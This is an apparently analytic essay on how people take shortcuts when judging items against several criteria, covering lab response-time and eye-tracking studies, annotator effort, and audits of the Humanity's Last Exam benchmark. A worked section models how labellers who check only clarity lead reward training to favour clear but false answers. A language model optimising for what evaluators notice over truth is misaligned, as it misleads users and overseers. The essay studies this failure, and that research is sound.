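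But matching a patient to a typical case works only for the cases the clinician thinks of. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50 per cent on average. The rest were given a list with three more diagnoses, and their probabilities for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69 per cent. The two figures should have been equal, because "none of the above" on the shorter list included the three extra diagnoses. The longer list also cut the average probability of gastroenteritis from 31 to 16 per cent.

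This fits *Support Theory* (1994), according to which people generally judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. It offers one explanation for the many missed schizoid diagnoses, since a clinician considering whether a patient resembles a borderline case may never think of schizoid disorder. It explains less of the gap in the rating study, because raters judging violations had the three features in front of them.

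A clinician can therefore defend departing from the rule if she considered the symptom and had grounds to discount it, but not if she never thought of the disorder, even though her diagnosis looks the same in both cases.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could show people the same objects and features, with an OR rule for violations in one version of the task and an AND rule in the other. Another group would answer the feature questions without seeing a rule, and the researchers would combine those answers using each rule.

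Averaging could also explain a whole verdict that differs from its parts. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than A or B alone, as if they were averaging the two. A rater who averages might check all three features of a meal and still let it pass, because the vegetables and the lack of sugar make up for the fried food.

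The table shows how the direct verdicts should differ from those implied by the feature answers.

| Explanation | Violations under OR | Violations under AND | Where the gap should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the doubt | fewer | fewer | borderline features |
| Stopping too soon | fewer | more | features that are hard to spot |
| Slips in the part answers | fewer | more | rules with more features |
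| Averaging | fewer | more | objects with a mixture of strong and absent features |
| Adding up doubts correctly | more | fewer | several uncertain features |

The existing study tested only the OR rule, under which four of the five explanations predict fewer violations. An AND rule would distinguish benefit of the doubt from the other three. A rater who stops too soon would see that a dog is large and report a violation without checking its coat or temper, while a rater who gives the benefit of the doubt would become even less likely to report one.

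To separate the remaining three explanations, the researchers would have to vary the objects. They could use features that are clearly present or absent but differ in how easy they are to find, such as a slogan across the chest or a small logo on a sleeve. If raters miss violations mainly when the small logo is the only feature, they are probably overlooking it. If they miss the large slogan just as often when nothing else is wrong with the outfit, averaging is more likely. If the gap comes from slips in the part answers, it should grow when the researchers add a fourth and fifth feature question, even if no photograph shows those features.

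## What do such shortcuts do to AI training and evaluation?

Developers who train a reward model on labellers' choices see which answer each labeller preferred, but not how the labeller decided. If labellers checked only some of the criteria, the reward model's scores will mostly reflect those criteria, and training a language model on the scores will push it towards answers that do well on them.

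Suppose labellers compare two answers to the same question, and a good answer must be both clear and true. Clarity is easy to judge, but checking truth takes work. For simplicity, assume that a labeller who checks a criterion judges it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and that the answers in each pair differ on only one criterion.

If everyone checks both criteria, 95 per cent of labellers choose the clearer answer when the pair differs in clarity, and 95 per cent choose the true one when it differs in truth. A reward model of the standard kind turns these percentages into a lead in score by taking the logarithm of the odds:

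ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

Being clear and being true are then worth 2.94 points each.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of labellers check only clarity. When both answers are equally clear, these labellers have nothing to go on and pick at random. The true answer wins 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68 per cent of the time, so truth is worth much less:

ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75

Clarity still adds 2.94 points. A clear but false answer now scores about 2.2 points more than a true but clumsy one, whereas careful labellers would have given the two equal scores. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of 68 per cent more precise, but it wouldn't raise it back to 95.

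The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. At one setting of that penalty, the best compromise is:

new share of each kind of answer ∝ old share × e^score

The table applies this to a model whose answers are clear half the time and true 60 per cent of the time, with no link between the two.

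| Kind of answer | Before training | All labellers check both | 60% check only clarity | All check only clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and true | 30% | 92% | 72% | 57% |
| Clear but false | 20% | 3% | 23% | 38% |
| True but unclear | 30% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Unclear and false | 20% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

Training improves the model in every column, because even the laziest labellers make it clearer. However, among answers that fail the rule, the share that are clear but false rises from 29 per cent before training to 82 per cent after training with 60 per cent partial checkers. A labeller who checks only clarity will accept these answers. If she also evaluates the finished model, and never misjudges clarity, she will approve 95 per cent of its answers when only 72 per cent meet both criteria.

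Truth improves in the middle columns because the model can become more truthful without becoming less clear. On a hard question that may not be possible. Suppose the model can give only a clear false answer or a clumsy true one, and starts out giving each half the time. The lead of 2.2 points then raises the share of clear false answers to 90 per cent. Halving the penalty, which lets training go further, raises it to 99 per cent. In the earlier case, the same change would have raised the share of true answers from 76 to 87 per cent. So whether more training makes the model more truthful depends on whether being truthful means giving up something the labellers notice more easily.

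The reward model learns the same scores if the 60 per cent try to check the truth and can't, since they too end up guessing between two equally clear answers. The developers would still need to know which is happening, because more time or better pay might help people who skip the check but not people who lack the knowledge to make it.

Labellers who see no difference in clarity may choose based on another feature, such as length or a confident tone, instead of picking at random. The reward model would then learn to score that feature too.

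### Raters noticed fewer mistakes in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used the language models of the time to test what a single quality score captures. They had one group of crowd workers score 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria the workers thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, a refusal of a reasonable request, or an inconsistency with information in the request.

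The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual mistakes and inconsistencies lowered it too, but by much less.

This result would occur if people who gave overall scores seldom checked the facts. But they may also have cared less about a wrong detail in a product description than about getting no description at all, and the instructions left that up to them. Measurement error could also explain part of the result. The workers who marked errors agreed less about factual mistakes than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Unreliable marks shrink the estimated effect of an error, even if the people giving overall scores penalised every real mistake in full.

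Simple inattention is a poor explanation. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different request, and workers rated these below the other answer more than 97 per cent of the time. This check catches workers who don't read the text, but not those who read it without looking anything up.

Workers also marked the misplaced answers as having more factual mistakes and more self-contradictions, although neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers' first impressions of the whole answer caused this, which would be a halo effect.

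In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, and had crowd workers rate 1,500 answers. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowd workers found too few factual mistakes and inconsistencies overall, especially in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual mistakes in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowd workers reported more.

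These workers had to answer a separate question about factual mistakes for every response, so they couldn't skip that criterion. They could still have judged it from tone alone, or looked for mistakes and failed to recognise them. The study didn't record what they looked up, so it can't show which happened. It does show that asking about a criterion separately doesn't guarantee that people check it. The researchers' own ratings are also an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were testing.

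Evidence that this affects training is weaker. Assertiveness and rated quality correlated at 0.68 across the answers. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with equal quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. A proper test would train copies of one model on either careful or careless labels and compare the results.

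Even the written reasons in newer datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference don't show which criteria an annotator checked. If she writes "clearer and better organised", developers learn what swayed her, but they can't tell whether she checked the facts and found both answers correct or didn't check them at all.

### Evaluators who merged their criteria

In a later study, *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed people with academic training applying a long list of criteria over three rounds of evaluation, with 23 prompts and four chatbots. Only six people took part, apparently the research team itself. Three were evaluators, one managed the materials, and two analysed the evaluations after rating the answers themselves.

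In the first round, evaluators scored each answer on criteria such as correctness, relevance and depth, and explained their scores. In the second, they saw a question for each criterion instead of its name. In the third, they answered yes-or-no questions about errors and described what they found.

The analysts concluded that in the first two rounds the evaluators had reduced the criteria to a few impressions of how complete, clear and natural an answer seemed. Evaluators sometimes explained a correctness score by citing the answer's depth or whether its information was up to date. They gave good scores to long answers with many references even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. Oliveira and colleagues connect this with an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in which longer answers made people more confident in a chatbot even when the answers were less accurate.

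One prompt asked for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom but allowed travel only in mid-May. The chatbot LeChat recommended three blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. The evaluators seldom reported such misplaced information. Another prompt asked about changes in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly said that the charter doesn't exist but listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators objected.

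An evaluator who lowers a correctness score because the answer is short hasn't quite skipped correctness. She may have misunderstood the word, or answered an easier question instead, which would be attribute substitution. In some cases the evaluators didn't understand the chatbot's answer, so they couldn't judge it. The analysts had only scores and comments, so they couldn't separate these cases from shortcuts.

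The study is too small to show how common any of this is. All six participants worked in communication technology and knew what the experiment was for. The analysts had to decide which criterion each comment was really about, and a different team might have decided differently. Oliveira and colleagues report that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. Tiredness is one possible reason, since both evaluators and analysts reported an overwhelming mental load. But the prompts and evaluation forms also changed from round to round, and the chatbots may have changed too.

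### Low-effort strategies among people who write questions

Shortcuts can enter a dataset before anyone judges an answer. For *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 crowd workers to write multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages. Each question had to be challenging, have a single correct answer, and require both the passage and the question to solve, which is an AND rule for the writer. A writer can easily produce a question with one correct answer by copying a sentence from the passage, but that question probably won't be challenging.

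The researchers recorded how long each worker took and what they typed. From this and the 1,225 finished questions they computed six signs of low effort:

- little time spent on the passage
- short questions or little typing
- the correct answer always in first place
- an answer taken from the first or last sentence
- the same wording in one question after another
- text copied from the passage

They averaged each sign over all of a worker's questions because a pattern across many answers can reveal a habit better than a single copied phrase can.

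Workers who scored high on these signs wrote questions that were easier for models that rely on known shortcuts, such as models that see only part of the material. Models trained on these questions also did worse on questions from other people. The researchers read the questions and found that more of those from high-scoring workers were invalid or needed only simple word matching.

The signs tended to occur in the same people. Malaviya and colleagues listed the top quarter of workers on each sign, and 14 per cent of workers were on at least four of the six lists. If the signs were unrelated, only about 4 per cent would be. Part of the overlap is unsurprising, since someone who finishes quickly has less time to type. A quarter of any group will be in its top quarter however hard everyone works, so the fact that 68 per cent of workers were on at least one list doesn't support their claim that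 few workers avoided such shortcuts entirely.

As a check, 49 of the workers took cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have tempting wrong answers that a person can avoid by thinking a little longer. Workers with more signs of low effort tended to do worse. But these tests also reflect general ability and, in the numerical version, skill at mathematics. Someone who struggles to write difficult questions may write a short, simple one even when trying her best. Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell for certain whether any particular worker took a shortcut. The finding that the models were harmed is better supported and doesn't depend on the workers' motives.

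### A test whose reviewers could leave the answer unverified

The best-documented case in AI evaluation is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that Zhai and colleagues later rechecked. A question belonged in it only if it was clear, had a correct reference answer, couldn't be solved by a simple internet search and was too hard for leading models.

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors describe how the organisers chose the questions. They offered $500,000 in prizes and first tried each question on several leading models. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts produced a question that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each of these one to three times and helped contributors improve them. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved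 the final set.

Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* had to supply a rationale, a written solution that explains the answer. Reviewers didn't have to verify a rationale fully if doing so would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Ríos (2025) describes this as an instruction to spend no more than five minutes on each rationale, but the rule allowed longer checks.

The instructions allowed reviewers to approve a question without working through its solution, so this case provides no evidence that experts secretly take shortcuts. It does show what can happen when a project leaves its hardest criterion partly unchecked.

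The difficulty test made such a gap riskier. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly is marked as failing, so nearly every such question passes the test. Suppose, hypothetically, that only 4 per cent of the 70,000 attempts involved a wrong reference answer and that all of them passed. They would account for 2,800 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 22 per cent. (Contributors may have made several attempts with the same question.) The organisers had selected questions that models appeared to get wrong, so reviewers had to find out which ones the models had really got wrong, and they could cut that check short.

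Fully checking all 13,000 submitted questions, at an hour each, would have taken 13,000 hours, so it was reasonable not to require it. But the final public set had only 2,500 questions. Reviewers could have left the slow check until last and applied it to every question that had passed the other checks. That would have taken about 2,500 hours if nearly all of those questions passed, and more if many had to be replaced.

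### How many of the answers were wrong?

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only questions in chemistry and biology. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29 per cent of the answers conflicted with published research. According to Ríos, there were 321 questions, and the literature supported about half the answers. For the remaining fifth or so, the result depended on interpretation.

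An answer that conflicts with the literature may still be right. The organisers accepted questions based on unpublished research, so a contributor could have known something that wasn't in the journals. Still, a test with short, unambiguous answers shouldn't have many such cases.

Phan and colleagues later reported 18 per cent for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and 15.4 per cent for the whole public set. They describe these figures as rates of expert disagreement, not error rates. If they reject questions by an OR rule, so that one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, the subset's figure rises to 25 per cent, much closer to FutureHouse's 29. The two audits also covered different questions, so the gap between 29 and 18 per cent needn't mean that either was careless.

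None of these figures measures how much damage the five-minute rule did, which would require comparing questions whose rationales reviewers had fully verified with questions whose rationales they hadn't. The disagreement among experts suggests that some doubtful answers would have survived even a full check, because the experts checking them might not have agreed.

The later recheck by Zhai and colleagues covered all subjects. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. A repair could involve only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the 46 per cent of questions they repaired did not necessarily all have wrong answers.

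Of the biology and medicine questions that failed the first stage of the recheck, over 92 per cent were sound as worded, but 38 per cent of the answers and 66 per cent of the rationales were invalid. The figures for mathematics were almost the same. The problems were concentrated in the parts that take longest to check, as one would expect if reviewers had read the questions more carefully than the solutions. But a long solution also has more places for a mistake, so it would probably contain more of them even if reviewers had checked everything equally well.

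One of the repaired questions was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another determines how much of it to accept. The question was what share of the draft would be accepted on average if both were the same model. The reference answer was "less than 1", with the rationale that graphics chips introduce small numerical differences in the calculations. In theory, the answer is exactly 1. The technical detail in the rationale could easily have persuaded a reviewer who didn't work out the answer, or one who tried to but didn't know the method well.

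### What wrong reference answers do to scores

Zhai and colleagues tested leading models from around the start of 2026 on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33 to 43 per cent. On the questions where the wording or the answer had changed, it rose from 14 to 52 per cent. Other models made similar gains, so many of the models' apparent errors were caused by faults in the test.

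No model overtook another, but some gaps narrowed. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5.1 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 on the original questions and 2.4 behind on the repaired ones. The models also seemed less overconfident after the repairs. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 45 to 36. A model that gives a correct answer with high confidence looks overconfident when the reference answer is wrong.

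These gains may be somewhat overstated. Human experts made the final decisions about repairs, but they could draw on models' answers and on repairs that models had proposed. If this made them more likely to settle on answers that models tend to give, the repaired test would favour the models.

A capable model loses a point when a test's reference answer is wrong. A wrong reference answer can do more harm in training, where developers often reward a model for matching it. A model trained on the original speculative decoding question would get no reward for the correct answer, 1, and would be rewarded for repeating the contributor's mistake.

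## Can response times and eye movements show which criteria were checked?

A false accept doesn't show whether the person skipped a criterion or misjudged it, and the crowd workers' decision times couldn't show this either. Psychologists have a stricter method, in which they compare one person's response times on many items judged by the same rule.

Townsend and Nozawa published the mathematics behind it in 1995. Fific, Little and Nosofsky (2010), in *Logical-Rule Models of Classification Response Times*, used it to study how people sort items into two categories. Each item was a pair of rectangles. The left one was red, in one of three strengths, and the right one contained a vertical line in one of three positions. An item belonged to category A only if its red wasn't the strongest and its line wasn't the furthest left, which is an AND rule.

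A pale red clearly passes the first criterion. A medium red passes too, but it looks more like the strongest red, so people take longer to judge it. The same goes for the line. Four kinds of item therefore pass the rule: both criteria easy to judge, both hard, or one of each. Researchers write H (highly distinguishable) for easy and L (less distinguishable) for hard, so RT(HL) is the average response time when the first criterion is easy and the second is hard. They combine the four averages into the mean interaction contrast:

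contrast = RT(LL) − RT(LH) − RT(HL) + RT(HH)

This is the delay that a hard second criterion causes when the first is also hard, minus the delay it causes when the first is easy.

Suppose that judging the colour takes 200 milliseconds when it is easy and 300 when it is hard, that judging the line takes 200 and 350, and that everything else, such as pressing the button, takes 300. In serial processing, a person judges the colour and then the line, so her response time is the sum of these times. A hard line adds 150 milliseconds whether the colour is easy or hard to judge, so the contrast is zero.

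In parallel processing, she judges the colour and the line at the same time and answers when the slower judgement is finished. If the colour is hard too, part of the extra time she needs for the line overlaps with the time she spends on the colour, so the contrast is negative.

She might also add the evidence from both features into one total and answer when the total is high enough. Suppose an easy feature supplies 3 units of evidence per second, a hard one supplies 1, and she needs 1.2 units. She then answers after 0.2 seconds if both features are easy, 0.3 if one is hard, and 0.6 if both are hard. A hard feature delays her more when the other is also hard, so the contrast is positive.

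The table gives the total times in milliseconds, with a last column for someone who checks only the colour.

| Passing item | Serial | Parallel | Pooled | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy (HH) | 700 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Colour easy, line hard (HL) | 850 | 650 | 600 | 500 |
| Colour hard, line easy (LH) | 800 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Both hard (LL) | 950 | 650 | 900 | 600 |
| Contrast | 0 | −100 | +200 | 0 |

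### What a skipped criterion does to the times

The contrast is also zero for the partial checker, so it can't distinguish her from a serial checker, who checks both criteria in turn. But a hard line slows only the serial checker, by 150 milliseconds. So if a person checks partially under an AND rule, the difficulty of the skipped criterion should not affect how long she takes to accept an item.

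Most people probably don't skip a criterion every time. If someone checks the colour first and then skips the line on a share s of the items that pass, her average time is:

time = other steps + colour check + (1 − s) × line check

A hard line then delays her by only (1 − s) times the full 150 milliseconds. If the observed delay is 60 milliseconds, she checked the line on about 40 per cent of the items she accepted. This estimate requires knowing the full delay, which researchers could measure by asking her a part question about the line alone. It also assumes that she skips easy and hard lines equally often. If she checks every easy line but skips half the hard ones, her average checking time, counting skipped checks as zero, is 200 milliseconds for easy lines and 175 for hard ones, so she seems to judge hard lines faster.

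The method also assumes selective influence, which here means that making the line harder to judge must not affect how long people take to judge the colour. Lentz, He and Townsend (2014) explain this assumption in *A new perspective on binaural integration using response time methodology*, a study of how quickly people detect a tone with one ear or both. Their data failed the tests for the assumption, so they couldn't use this method to tell serial from parallel processing. Literature screening could easily have the same problem. A paper that is vague about its country may be badly written throughout, so the participants' ages may also take longer to find. A screener who never looks for the country would still be slower on such papers and would wrongly appear to be checking it.

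### Items that fail the rule

A second test uses the items people reject. Say it takes 250 milliseconds to notice that either feature fails, and the other times stay the same.

| Failing item | Colour first, stops at a failure | Colour first, always checks both | Both at once, stops at a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour fails, line easy | 550 | 750 | 550 |
| Colour fails, line hard | 550 | 900 | 550 |
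| Line fails, colour easy | 750 | 750 | 550 |
| Line fails, colour hard | 850 | 850 | 550 |

When the colour fails, a harder line delays someone who always checks both criteria, but not someone who stops there. The last two rows show whether the person who stops works serially or in parallel, which the first two can't show because both kinds of checker take 550 milliseconds. A hard colour delays a serial checker because she has to get past it before she reaches the line, whereas a parallel checker can reject the item as soon as she notices that the line fails. People who pool the criteria are slower to reject an item that fails one criterion if it clearly passes the other, because the clear pass counts as evidence for accepting it.

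If the line's difficulty has no effect on items rejected for their colour, the person is probably short-circuiting validly. If it has no effect on accepted items either, she is probably checking only the colour. In that case she would still reject the first two items in the table after 550 milliseconds, just as a valid short-circuiter would, but she would wrongly accept the last two.

Errors would normally reveal a partial checker before her response times did. Fific and colleagues derived their predictions for people who make few mistakes, and Cheng and Little (2025), in *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, point out that stopping early on items that pass would cause many errors. Response times could be more informative where near-miss items are rare or nobody knows the right answers. The delay should be missing even on items that the partial checker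 was right to accept.

### Experiments with rectangles and faces

Five students at Indiana University took part in the first experiment by Fific and colleagues. The researchers told two of them to check the line first and three to check the colour first, and to stop if the item failed that check. Over five sessions, the first of which was treated as practice, each student saw each of the nine items 465 times, with feedback after every mistake. Participants made few errors, and they were much faster to reject an item when it failed the criterion they were told to check first.

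This shows that the method can detect short-circuiting when researchers have asked people to do it, but not that people would do it unprompted. The later paper *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* (Blunden, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reports that people judged features in separate places serially and stopped when they could. They still worked serially when they had to learn the rule by trial and error, and when the researchers pressed them for speed. For features that overlap in space, Little, Nosofsky and colleagues (2013) report a mixture of serial and parallel processing.

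Blunden and colleagues also tested 16 people on faces that a computer had blended from four originals, so that neither criterion had an obvious name. Some participants pooled the two criteria, while others judged both at once and stopped as soon as one was enough to decide. The researchers didn't report the contrast, because in pilot data the times weren't in the order it requires. Instead, they fitted models of each process to the full spread of each person's times. The main data have the same ordering problem. One participant took 763 milliseconds on average when both criteria were hard, but 825 and 928 when only one was. Parallel processing doesn't make two hard judgements faster than one, yet her contrast would be about −263, which looks like parallel processing.

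Errors on near-miss items do not by themselves show that someone skipped a criterion. Two participants who saw the faces upside down wrongly accepted 47 per cent of those that failed one criterion and clearly passed the other, but only 13 and 14 per cent when the pass was narrow. They could have produced this pattern by ignoring the failed criterion, or by pooling both and letting a clear pass make up for a failure. The pattern may also be partly due to the faces themselves, since similarity ratings suggest that changing one feature altered how the other looked.

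Cheng and Little used drawn faces that differed in the distance between the eyes and the height of the lips. In the best-fitting model, people judged the two features one at a time on some trials and both at once on others. They also describe an earlier study with similar drawings, in which people given an OR rule mostly judged both features at once and stopped when either was enough. Under an AND rule, there was some evidence that people pooled information from the two features. People may therefore change their method with the rule, or from one item to the next.

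Group averages can therefore be misleading. If half the participants have a contrast of −100 and the other half have +200, the average is +50, which could wrongly suggest that everyone pools the evidence. Researchers avoid this problem by testing each person hundreds of times on every item.

### What people look at and what they say they ignored

Eye tracking seems more direct. People have to move their eyes to read because only about 2 per cent of their field of view falls on the part of the eye that sees fine detail. An eye tracker records fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, typically for 200 to 500 milliseconds.

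Studies of attribute non-attendance are the closest to compound judgements. In them, participants say which product they would buy, so there is no right answer, and ignoring a feature they don't care about isn't a mistake.

In *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments*, Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2013) had 40 students choose one of three baskets of food on each of 12 cards. Each basket had a price and red, amber or green labels for its levels of salt, sugar, fat and saturated fat. Afterwards, the students said which of these five attributes they had ignored.

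The students' answers were a poor guide to where they had looked. Those who said they had ignored an attribute didn't look at it significantly fewer times than the others did. They gave price and saturated fat a somewhat smaller share of their attention, but the answers explained at most about 10 per cent of the variation in those shares. Four students who said they had ignored sugar had spent more than the average share of their fixations on it. The one student who never looked at a price named price as one of the two attributes they had considered.

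The researchers counted an attribute as fully viewed on a card only if the student fixated on it at least twice, since comparing options takes more than one look. Of the 40 students, 35 did not fully view every attribute on at least one card, but only six missed the same attribute on most cards.

Both measures helped to predict choices. An attribute that students said they had ignored still had about 65 per cent of its usual influence, and one they had mostly not looked at had about 38 per cent. The second figure is based on only six people and is very uncertain. Balcombe and colleagues suggest that "I ignored it" often means "it didn't matter much to me". If raters use the phrase in the same way, asking them afterwards whether they checked the country won't reveal much about whether they did.

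### Does not looking prove that someone didn't know?

Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues (2017) compared eye movements with choices in *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*. They showed 81 American coffee buyers pairs of packages with different prices and up to four sustainability labels. In each of eight rounds, the buyers chose one package or neither.

The number of attributes counted as ignored depended heavily on how the researchers defined looking. Buyers ignored the price in 10 per cent of choices if one fixation on it counted as looking, 25 per cent if two were required, and 41 per cent if two were required on the price of at least one package.

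The researchers tried six definitions of ignoring an attribute. Price still affected the choices of buyers classed as ignoring it under all six definitions, and the organic label did under five. Of the 30 estimates for ignored attributes, 17 were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but that is weak evidence of no effect in a sample this small. The carbon footprint label often had no clear effect even on people who had looked at it.

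To explain how a price that buyers hadn't looked at could change their choices, Van Loo and colleagues suggest that buyers may have recognised familiar information in their peripheral vision. The labels were large and close together. The two packages never had the same label, so buyers could also have worked out what was on one package from the other. The eye tracker may have made mistakes, and its software didn't count fixations shorter than 80 milliseconds.

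These explanations apply less to a screener with a long document, because she has to look directly at a sentence in the methods section to read it, whereas she could recognise a familiar logo without doing so. If her eyes never reach the only sentence that names the country, she almost certainly didn't learn the country from the paper. She might still guess it from the authors' names, so her eye movements are evidence of what she read, but not necessarily of what she considered.

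Eye movements are better evidence that a criterion was skipped than that it was checked. A screener searching for ages may fixate on "Portuguese care homes" without thinking about the second criterion, country. An eye tracker would record much the same thing if she noticed Portugal, remembered the rule and pressed the wrong button.

### More criteria, more gaps

People are less likely to look at every attribute when there are more of them. In *Lost in the crowd?*, Spinks and Mortimer (2016) asked 32 university staff and doctoral students to choose between a conventional medicine, a complementary one and neither. Each question described the medicines by three to eight attributes. All 32 participants looked at every attribute in one of the two questions with three attributes, and 88 per cent did in the other. In the two questions with eight, 53 and 50 per cent did. Tiredness doesn't explain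 the drop, because half the participants started with the longest questions.

Part of the fall occurs because eight attributes give people more chances to miss one than three do. Recommendation, side effects and place of sale appeared in every question. On average, 2 per cent of participants missed each of these in the shortest questions and 5 per cent in the longest. Most of the additional misses involved the added attributes, such as price, warnings and a traffic-light logo. The biggest change came when the researchers introduced realistic product labels, which also added a lot of text, so the number of attributes may matter less than the amount of reading.

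Only ten participants missed the same share of attributes in every question. This makes it hard to divide raters into those who skip attributes and those who don't, because the same rater may skip the country on one paper and look it up on the next.

### Faster work and worse work in a 2026 corpus

Few annotation projects have eye trackers, but many record when each label was submitted. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) used such records in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students who were native Setswana speakers labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

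The students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Their agreement (kappa) also fell, from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The two changes happened at different times, which suggests that rushing did not cause the drop in agreement. Speed increased most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the ones they agreed about.

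Agreement was most closely related to how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time are in a similar frame of mind. But the students mostly worked at around the same time in the early batches, when they were also fresher. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been sitting in the same room, and the timestamps can't show whether they talked.

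The study measured quality as agreement, which can stay high when everyone skips the same criterion. The task mostly required a single judgement. Only the "mixed" label had an AND rule, since a tweet had to express both positive and negative feelings. Too few tweets received that label to test whether the students stopped at the first feeling they found. The study does show that a project can't treat speed as a substitute for quality. Annotators can get faster through practice or valid short-circuiting as well as by skipping criteria.

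### Could a project run the laboratory test on its annotators?

The main obstacle is the number of judgements. To find out whether a hard second criterion slows someone down, a researcher compares her average time on accepted items where it is hard with her average where it is easy. With N accepted items, half of each kind, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = 2 × standard deviation of the times / √N

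In the experiment with rectangles, each person saw the passing items almost 1,500 times after the practice session. If the response times had a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the standard error would be about 10 milliseconds, small enough to detect a delay of 150 milliseconds.

Suppose a screener's times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and a hard country check should take her 10 seconds longer than an easy one. After 125 accepted papers, the standard error of the estimated delay is 3.6 seconds, so a researcher could usually tell a 10-second delay from none. A permanent member of staff might accept that many papers in a few weeks. The average crowd worker in the experiment by Ramírez and colleagues judged about seven texts. If she accepted three of them, the standard error would be 23 seconds.

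Combining many workers' times gives a more precise average, but it doesn't show which workers skipped a check. If the average delay is 5 seconds instead of 10, every worker may be skipping the country check half the time, or half the workers may always be skipping it.

Pauses add more noise. In the laboratory, a tone signals the next item, and participants answer within a second or two. An annotator may take a phone call halfway through a paper, and the log counts the call as reading time. Researchers can leave out extreme times or use medians, but a 30-second interruption looks the same in the log as 30 seconds of reading.

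Long texts also make it harder to decide what counts as a hard criterion. A screener who reads every paper from beginning to end takes equally long whether the country is in the title or at the end of the methods section. If the country were moved there to make it harder to check, the most careful screener would show no delay and look like a partial checker. It would be safer to leave the country in the same place and make it harder to recognise, for example by naming Mwanza instead of Tanzania. A careful reader who doesn't know the city has to look it up, while someone who isn't checking the country takes no longer than before.

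A project could avoid much of this by hiding each section of a paper until the screener clicks on it. If the participants' ages appear only in one section and the country only in another, the log shows which facts she could have seen before she answered. If she opens the section on ages, finds that the paper fails and rejects it, she has short-circuited validly. If she finds that it passes and accepts it without opening the section on the country, she has checked only part of the rule, and a single paper is enough to show it. The log still can't show whether she read what she opened. The extra click also makes each check slightly more work, which might lead her to skip more checks.

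## Can the labels themselves reveal a skipped criterion?

A project without an eye tracker can still use its screeners' labels to check for skipped criteria. If it already knows the correct labels for some papers, it can choose ones that a screener would mislabel by skipping a criterion.

The trial from the Portuguese care homes is one such paper, because only its country rules it out. A screener who never looks up the country will accept it and every paper like it. The most direct test is therefore to mix near-miss papers into her work, some that fail only on country and some that fail only on age, and compare how often she accepts each kind. If she wrongly accepts 30 per cent of the first kind and 5 per cent of the second, something is going wrong with the country criterion in particular.

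A standard formula gives the number of judgements it takes to tell two such rates apart:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p̄ is their average, and n is the number of judgements of each kind. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it detects a real difference four times out of five. For rates of 5 and 30 per cent, the formula gives (1.053 + 0.426)² / 0.0625, or about 35. A more cautious version for small samples gives about 43. Smaller differences need many more judgements, and telling 5 per cent from 15 takes about 140 of each kind.

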